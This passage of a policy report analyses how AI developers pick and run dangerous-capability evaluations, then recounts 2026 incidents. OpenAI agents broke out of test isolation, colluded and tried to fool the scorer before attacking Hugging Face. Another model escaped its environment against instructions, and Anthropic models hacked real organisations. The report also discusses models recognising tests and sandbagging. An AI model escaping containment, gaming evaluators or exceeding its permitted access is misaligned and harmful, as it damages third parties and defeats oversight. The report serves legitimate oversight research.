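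Anthropic also changes its policy often. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone looking for a coverage gap has to find out which one applied when a model came out. The company publishes a record of the changes. For example, Anthropic (2026) explains that it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May to track the danger more closely.

Google DeepMind's scope differs from OpenAI's most clearly on manipulation, for which Google DeepMind has a test on human participants and an alert threshold. This shows that a developer can write such a threshold and test against it, though it doesn't prove that the threshold is in the right place.

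### Tests that stand in for other tests

Sometimes a company relies on a test of something similar instead of testing for a risk separately. OpenAI does this with chemical weapons. It states in a footnote to its framework that it treats biological evaluations as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. If a model does well enough in biology, the company prepares safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons.

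Testing biology in place of chemistry works only if models are at least as dangerous in biology as in chemistry. A model that was poor at virology but could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would score below the threshold, and the developer would have no chemistry result to correct that assessment. The greater severity of biological attacks is a good reason to test biology first, but it is not evidence that a biology score predicts a chemistry score.

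The problem currently has little practical effect at the High level, because OpenAI has already placed models such as GPT-5.5 at that level for the combined category, so the safeguards apply regardless of what a chemistry test would have shown. The problem would return at the Critical level, where OpenAI would again rely on biology tests to assess both biological and chemical risk.

Anthropic's reporting in 2025 followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but its threat models and nearly all the named tests focused on biology. The biology tests included long virology tasks and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, so it released the model with them. In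 2024, Anthropic had described those safeguards as aimed particularly at misuse in all four fields. In effect, it used a handful of biology tests to set the level of protection against chemical and nuclear misuse as well. Anthropic's more recent reporting covers chemistry more broadly, and the Future of Life Institute's summary for Claude Opus 4.7 includes a chemical result.

A company may lack the legal access it needs to test properly for nuclear risks. Anthropic therefore works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, which assesses whether its models could help nuclear weapons spread. Anthropic says the information is so sensitive that a private company would find this hard to do alone. Anthropic, the NNSA and the department's national laboratories have also built a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying nuclear content from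 harmless content.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same obstacle in assessing nuclear risk. OpenAI made nuclear weapons a Research Category and promised to consult national security officials about how to assess the risk. Anthropic gave the testing to an agency with the necessary clearance. A company therefore needs outside help to measure nuclear risk well.

Working with a government partner can also make the testing harder for outsiders to check. The agency knows far more about nuclear weapons than an AI company does, but it may have good reasons to keep both the questions and the answers secret. The risk is then "tested but not reported", and readers have to trust the agency as well as the company.

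For automated research, Anthropic uses a third kind of substitute, testing one field in place of several. It names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security, but for now it evaluates only AI research. Its stated reasons are that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than the other fields. It adds that automated AI research could by itself speed up AI so much that all the other dangers would follow quickly.

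If that is right, a test of AI research ability should give the earliest warning. But Anthropic has set its threshold for AI research very high. A model reaches it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it contributes to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A model well below the threshold could still greatly speed up the design of a particular weapon, and a test of AI research ability wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

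### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what twelve companies had committed to in their frameworks. They did the work at SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and published a quotation or an explanation to support each score.

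Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on each criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the peer ceiling.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

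The first row matters most for deciding what to test. It covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and models how a risk leads to harm. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. They tend to work from categories set in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and don't commit to any process for noticing dangers outside them.

Stelling and colleagues also found that no company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which they describe as the maximum risk it will accept, stated as both a probability and a severity. In its framework, for example, OpenAI quantifies the harm as thousands of deaths but doesn't specify how likely that harm would have to be before the company refused to release a model.

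The researchers scored companies' written commitments, so the percentages may overstate or understate what companies do. They focused more on whether a commitment existed than on its quality, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. Their criteria come largely from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote this assessment. A different group might have chosen different criteria. The researchers also note that the low scores may partly reflect how young the field is, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods.

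Comparing companies with each other is more informative than measuring how far each falls short of 100%. The median company could triple its score by copying commitments its competitors have already made. The assessment predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite and OpenAI's second framework in May, so the ranking may have changed.

### The argument over a narrow list

The main argument for a short list of risks to test is that serious testing takes a lot of work, and a company has to repeat at least some of it for every release. A company that had to test for forty risks might well test each one superficially. OpenAI deliberately set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

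Requiring tracked risks to be measurable also limits the company's discretion. If nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the company could decide either way, and the rule requiring safeguards would do little to restrain it.

Defenders of the Research Categories can also argue that naming an untested risk is more honest than leaving it out. OpenAI says that it has no routine test for nuclear weapons and explains why, when it could have made its record look more complete by not mentioning them. Critics who count coverage gaps without considering this will give companies a reason to name fewer risks.

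The argument against requiring risks to be measurable is that a company can leave a risk off the tracked list because it has no test for it, and then has less pressure to develop one. Mowshowitz complained that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". A danger can be large even if it is too new or complicated to measure easily.

OpenAI would reply that it has promised to develop better tests for the Research Categories. In its governance framework, the company also says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold in its tracked categories when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It could apply the same caution to a risk for which it has no good test, for example by requiring basic safeguards until it has one. OpenAI has only five Research Categories, so this would be less burdensome than requiring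 safeguards for every possible danger.

The fifth criterion admits a harm that builds up slowly only if nothing could be done about it, and companies can usually do something about a chatbot. For example, a model might make some of its users emotionally dependent on it. The damage may take months to appear and affects one person at a time. OpenAI can retrain the model or withdraw it, as it did within days with the update that flattered users. The framework would therefore count the harm as remediable, even though these measures don't help users who have already been hurt.

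Such harms are also easier to exclude if deaths are counted per incident. If a chatbot contributed to the deaths of sixty users in sixty separate cases over a year, the total would exceed the figure of 50 in the governance framework, but no single incident would. OpenAI could still include the risk, because its definition gives that figure only as an example of severe harm, but the definition doesn't require it to.

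Most people on either side would probably accept a short list if companies revised it as they learned more. OpenAI promises to review its Research Categories periodically, but it sets no deadline for developing a test or for deciding whether to track a risk. The May 2026 document repeats the April 2025 explanation about nuclear weapons almost word for word, including the statement that the risk "cannot be fully studied" outside a classified setting.

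## When no good test exists or the test is too slow

A company may name a risk, intend to test for it and still have no useful result when the model is ready for release. There may be no test that experts trust, or the best one may take longer than the company needs to build its next model. When the company does run a test, it may cover only part of the question, the model may detect that it is being tested, or the score may be too close to the maximum to be informative. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that AI companies and outside evaluators both consider the science of evaluation far from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

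### Risks without an accepted test

The European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code names the same four large-scale risks that OpenAI adopted in May 2026. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well popular public benchmarks cover these risks.

They searched the documents of five large developers for commonly used benchmarks, chose five, and added a newer one called Humanity's Last Exam. They left out tests of coding and mathematics, which they thought had little direct relevance to safety. That gave them 194,955 questions. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, label each question by which of 22 abilities and tendencies from the code the question tested. They compared its labels with experts' labels on 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

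| Risk in the EU code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88% figure for manipulation is misleading. Prandi and colleagues counted false statements and social bias as components of manipulation, so most questions about facts or stereotypes were included in the total. A question with several labels could also be counted more than once. Only 642 questions tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

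The 844 questions on loss of control are also less relevant than they sound. Of these, 813 concern a model's alignment with human values, and most of those come from philosophy exams. A model could know what each ethical theory says and still ignore its instructions.

A review of six benchmarks that mostly measure knowledge can't establish that no better test exists. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out confidential evaluations, yet they conclude that "we lack any standardized method" for detecting the three abilities that none of the benchmark questions covered. That conclusion is too strong, at least for AI research, because RE-Bench, a public set of seven research engineering tasks, dates from 2024.

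Developers now report tests for all three of these abilities, or for something close to them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro four challenges on acting stealthily and eleven on understanding its own situation. It also used five of the RE-Bench tasks and dropped the other two because they need internet access. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could take covert actions. Meta tested whether Muse Spark would sabotage AI research and whether it would copy itself out of the company's control. The copying test is the closest of these to a test of self-replication.

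Companies still don't agree on what the results mean. Google DeepMind treats misalignment as an exploratory area and has no explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk it will accept. Anthropic ran task-based tests of Opus 4.7's ability to do AI research but didn't use them to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. It relied on the trend in a combined capability score and on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and the progress of internal research. Outsiders can't repeat this assessment, though it may be better evidence than a benchmark score.

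### What a human uplift trial takes

For biological weapons, the problem is usually time and money. Developers have plenty of biology question sets, and models do well on them. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But good answers may not help someone with no lab experience do the lab work. A human uplift trial can measure whether they help.

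*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Each group had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

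The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that laboratories commonly use. Nobody taught the participants how to do them, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

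The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). There was no detectable difference between the groups on this measure, but with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

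Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The AI group did get further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of the AI group completed the step. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

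This is reassuring about novices using models from mid-2025, but much less so about skilled users or later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Many participants may not have known how to use the models effectively. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might let a model diagnose what went wrong.

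The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released during the trial, and the researchers added them to it. By early June 2026, the flagships were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A company that waited for a trial like this before every release would have to release models far less often and pay for a lot of laboratory time. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours.

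The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies in its July 2026 Index had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed. The Institute didn't count Google DeepMind's manipulation study, which measured how the model affected people's beliefs rather than how much it helped someone do harm. Some companies had run trials on earlier models. Anthropic ran two for Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with PhDs had to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, but none for Opus 4.7.

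Google DeepMind chose the cheaper option of sharing a trial. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro cites preliminary results from Active Site, then called Panoplia Laboratories, the organisation behind the trial by Hong and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial. But the participants had used the Gemini 2.5 series, so the trial couldn't show how much more Gemini 3 Pro would have helped them.

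### Cheaper trials

Researchers can also run uplift trials on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of novices: ten people without a scientific background, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience, who worked on longer computer-based tasks. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, reports that novices with AI consistently beat those with only internet search, and did better than trained experts on several benchmarks.

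These results differ greatly from those of the laboratory trial, for at least two possible reasons, which could both be true. The computer tasks may leave out the manual work that stops most novices, and so exaggerate the danger. The laboratory trial may have been too small and its participants too inexperienced with AI, so that it understates the danger.

A laboratory trial might also cost less if researchers didn't try to settle the question with a single number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot in a working laboratory, concludes that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies and recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. That would make small trials more useful, but also give a company more room to interpret an awkward result in its own favour.

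### When evaluators run short of compute and staff

Automated tests avoid the cost of recruiting people, but they can still be expensive. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran models on seven benchmarks with different limits on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only when they could use more than 10 million tokens. They needed at least 30 million to solve one simulated attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours.

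AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises steeply with the time a person would need. A task that would take a person an hour takes a model millions of tokens, and one that would take a week takes billions. If testers allow only a few million, a model may fail a long task because it ran out of tokens, not because it lacks the ability. The dangerous tasks that matter most tend to be long, so testers with a tight budget miss the abilities they most need to find.

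Outside evaluators have less money than the companies they test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that several testers often have to share one connection to an unreleased model. They quickly reach its usage limit and can't finish large evaluations before the model is released. Some testers said the time they have before release had shrunk from weeks to days.

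There are also few people to do the work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that AI companies now want to place inside their own operations. Nobody has settled who will pay for these placements. More money would help with compute fairly quickly, but it takes longer to train someone who can judge whether a model's virology advice would work.

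### Testing with and without safeguards

A company can test a model's abilities before adding safeguards, or test what users can get out of it afterwards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should do both, because what each result means depends on the other.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the company can conclude |
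|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Release is probably safe, even if anyone can download the model |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but a more capable model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Restricted access may be safe if the company protects the model from theft and tampering |
| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | The company needs stronger safeguards before any release |

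If a company tests only the finished product, it can't tell the first row from the third, because the model refuses in both. Testing only the unprotected model can show that the model is dangerous but not whether the safeguards work, so the company can't tell the third row from the fourth.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared four older models in a small demonstration. It used mild chemistry questions to estimate what each model knew, then turned the questions into realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have looked equally risky on a test of knowledge alone.

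The researchers had no access to model versions without safeguards, so the mild questions were only a stand-in for a proper capability test. They also acknowledged that their cut-offs for "dangerous" were arbitrary.

An early 2025 review of company reports found that few companies reported both kinds of test. Practice has since improved. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, Meta and xAI now report tests on versions of their models that rarely or never refuse, though not for every risk. OpenAI gave outside researchers versions of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for biology and cybersecurity. The institute's entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists extra thinking time, tools and repeated prompting but no version with fewer refusals, though Google DeepMind may still have used one.

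Meta's report on Muse Spark is the clearest example of testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The safeguards lowered the model's chemical and biological risk rating from "high" to "moderate or lower", which shows how much the company relies on them.

Safeguard tests that rely on single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a dangerous request in the first message and then provide the same help ten messages later, after the user has gradually changed the context.

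### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, just as people drive more carefully when they see a police car. Developers may therefore learn little from the test about how the model normally behaves.

AISI measured this recognition by asking models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

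The fall in unprompted mentions is a problem because system cards usually measure test recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for such mentions. By that measure, Opus 4.6 would have seemed less aware of tests than Opus 4.5, even though it was much better at identifying them.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, researchers inserted remarks about being in a test into the reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found little effect on their answers. In another, such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. A third found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that someone was evaluating them.

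The same review describes work suggesting that models recognise safety tests more readily than capability tests. If so, recognition is a bigger problem for tests of whether a model would deceive its developer than for tests of whether it can find a software flaw. A model that recognises a capability test could still sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

Nobody yet has a reliable way to make every test look like ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that developers limit their claims instead. If a model behaved well in a test it could recognise, the developer would claim only that it behaves well under those conditions. This would make safety claims more accurate, but it would not establish how the model behaves the rest of the time.

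### Tests that have become too easy

For several years, companies could easily justify releasing a model by pointing to its low score. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained in January 2025 that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon if it can't pass a biology quiz. Once models pass the quiz, companies can no longer use this argument and need other evidence that their models are not dangerous, even though passing doesn't prove danger.

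This has already happened with many hacking tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, Claude Opus 4.7 had a 96% success rate on 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. A much more dangerous model could score at most four percentage points higher, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish the two. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had reached the ceiling on nearly all of its tests of this type.

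Anthropic did have harder tests, including one that could still distinguish between models after the puzzles had stopped being useful. In that test, models tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.7 took partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6 but did much worse than Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Harder tests cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but put other people's systems at risk.

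Developers may also get little warning that a test is about to become useless. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access.

### Which gaps these problems excuse

Cost and time are good reasons not to run a laboratory trial on every model, but they don't excuse having no evidence about uplift. Anthropic ran two controlled trials for Opus 4.6, Google DeepMind used a shared trial, and a computer-based study needs no laboratory. A company could also run a full trial once a year and state in each system card which model the trial covered and how much better the new model scores on related tests.

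Developers that lack an accepted test for a risk can reasonably decline to set a precise threshold, but they should still measure the risk in some way. For example, while OpenAI was still working out how to assess manipulation, it could have tried Google DeepMind's or Anthropic's approach on its next model and published the result as a rough first measurement.

Rough tests can create false confidence. A company might run thousands of questions on bias and then describe its model as thoroughly tested, or treat a low score as reliable when its testers had run out of tokens. The company can reduce this danger by explaining what the test leaves out. Rough tests are better at warning of danger than at proving safety. If novices with a new model do far better on written virology tasks than novices with the previous one, the company has a reason to pay for a laboratory trial, or to strengthen its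 safeguards without waiting for one.

Developers have the least excuse for testing a model only with safeguards or only without them, because they control the model and can make a version that doesn't refuse, as several companies already do. Outside evaluators have a better excuse because they can test only the versions that developers give them.

A developer still has a result to report when a model recognises a test or gets nearly everything right. Either problem justifies uncertainty about what the result means, but the developer should disclose that uncertainty in the system card. Anthropic was able to tell readers that its hacking puzzles had become too easy because it had run them and had harder tests for comparison.

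## Risks that arise before a model is released

Testing a model just before release makes sense when the danger comes from customers, but it may be too late for a model that can use a computer by itself. Such a model can do damage while its developer is still training it, testing it or letting staff work with it. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during safety tests. OpenAI never intended to release the model responsible for most of its incident, so a rule requiring tests before public release would not have covered that model.

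Axios reported in July 2026 that some evaluators want outside testing during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo would gain work from earlier testing, but the year's incidents support his view.

### From training to release

The order varies between companies and the stages overlap, but a model typically goes through something like this:

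| Stage | Who uses the model | Tests and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody directly, since the model practises on automated tasks | Reviews of the tasks and of the model's behaviour |
| Internal testing | The developer's testers, often with safeguards switched off | Dangerous capability evaluations, some of them built by outside partners |
| Limited staff use | A few teams that are testing or developing the model | Monitoring, plus any tests the company requires first |
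| Broad staff use | Many teams, for ordinary work | Monitoring |
| External testing | Outside evaluators, for days or weeks | Third-party evaluations, which may start before broad staff use or finish after it |
| Public release | Customers | A system card, safeguards and further monitoring |

In the survey for its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Only OpenAI chose the answer "External safety tests were completed after broad internal deployment," which means its staff were already using a model widely when outsiders finished testing it. One other company answered that its tests came before, and the companies that gave no answer may have done the same as OpenAI.

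Someone may still have tested GPT-5.5 before staff used it. The question to OpenAI covered only external tests and when they ended, and OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model as well as the final candidates. But if those testers had found something alarming in their last few days, many OpenAI employees would already have been using the model.

The survey also asked what testing each company requires before broad internal use. OpenAI skipped the standard answers and wrote that internal use becomes "a meaningful surface to consider" once a model is highly capable at hacking. A model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research could then plausibly succeed. OpenAI said it was speeding up its work on evaluations and safeguards for internal use. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use.

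Outsiders have difficulty finding missing safety tests at this stage because a model that stays inside the company may have no system card. Anthropic's risk reports help because they can cover unreleased models. In August 2026 the company disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release and that appeared more powerful than its Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

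Safeguards can also fail to cover people who use a model before its public release. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with filters that stop them from helping with biological weapons. But the filters did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A large group of users was uncovered for eleven months, even though Anthropic had identified the risk and built a safeguard against it. This doesn't show that any contractor sought such help.

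### The internal deployment that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, which conflicted with OpenAI's instructions. Several people working on the same benchmark used the model's method before OpenAI took the post down. In another case, the model got around a security check while trying to obtain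 other systems' private solutions to a problem.

OpenAI's framework already covered this kind of risk under two Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, but its existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour. Many safety controls also check each action separately, and here a series of acceptable-looking actions could add up to something nobody would have approved.

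OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

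OpenAI argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so a company should start with limited use, watch it closely and be ready to stop. Its own experience supports this, because staff who used the model found problems that the tests had missed, and the company could fix them before more people had access. The argument is a weaker defence of broad internal use before outside tests are complete, because the damage from a mistake is harder to contain when many teams have the model.

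OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. On the same day, its investigators found evidence that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. This evidence doesn't contradict the statement, which concerned staff use, because the attack had happened during evaluations.

### How a hacking test became an attack on Hugging Face

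OpenAI uses a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It runs the benchmark with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to have no open internet access. In July 2026, agents (copies of a model that act through software tools) got online during these tests. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found an unapproved way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

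Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI had identified the danger before the incident. Cybersecurity was one of its Tracked Categories, and its survey answer had described how a capable model might act against the company from inside. The test it used, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can hack, but the attack depended on whether the model would hack something outside its task. OpenAI built an evaluation of that tendency only after the incident. Until then it relied on the isolation of the test environment and on security alerts. It also monitored the written reasoning of some models, but mainly when staff used them for coding rather than in research work such as these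 evaluations.

The same report gives a timeline of earlier signs:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to get online to finish a task and failed.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. Around that time an internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating without permission. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
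- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents got online again.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the intrusion to itself only after another internal alert on 19 July.

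OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The response on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because by then staff knew which evaluation was causing the problem and could have stopped it.

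OpenAI might have caught the tendency even earlier. When it later reviewed the records of one of the model's training runs, it found that the model had probed off-limits systems more often as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour because it helped the model complete tasks. These records existed before the attack, although such a pattern is easier to find once you know what to look for.

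By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It also tightened isolation and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations. The most severe alerts now reach staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

OpenAI also reported that models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This result is reassuring for customers, but less so for tests of maximum ability, in which OpenAI deliberately removes some of the safeguards.

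Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's review, which did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR said that the report notes any redactions important to its conclusions. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped validate key findings in OpenAI's own investigation.

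### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All three incidents happened in exercises involving an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected.

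Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, in records that its first search had missed.

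Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed sabotage as its first threat from autonomous AI, and in April Anthropic considered how Claude Mythos Preview might copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. These dangers are related to the incidents but don't match them exactly, because the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. Anthropic had reported the closest match in earlier system cards, which describe milder cases of models acting recklessly to finish a task or explaining away evidence that they should stop.

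Anthropic had named the behaviour and tested for it, but never in a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether the targets were real and no solution within the permitted limits. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

In its June system card covering Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk "very low". Anthropic normally runs these exercises before release, so it probably already had the record of the Mythos 5 attack and had not noticed it. In August, it raised its broader estimate of misalignment risk to "low", citing the recent incidents, according to Axios.

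Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its recent work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident strengthens this criticism, because Anthropic took about seven months to find it. Anthropic can fairly reply that it found all four incidents itself, and that the two organisations it first reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

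Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, partly because the models kept stating in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

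Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It is hard to tell how much this improvement means for real use, because this time the models' claims that they were in a simulation were correct. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

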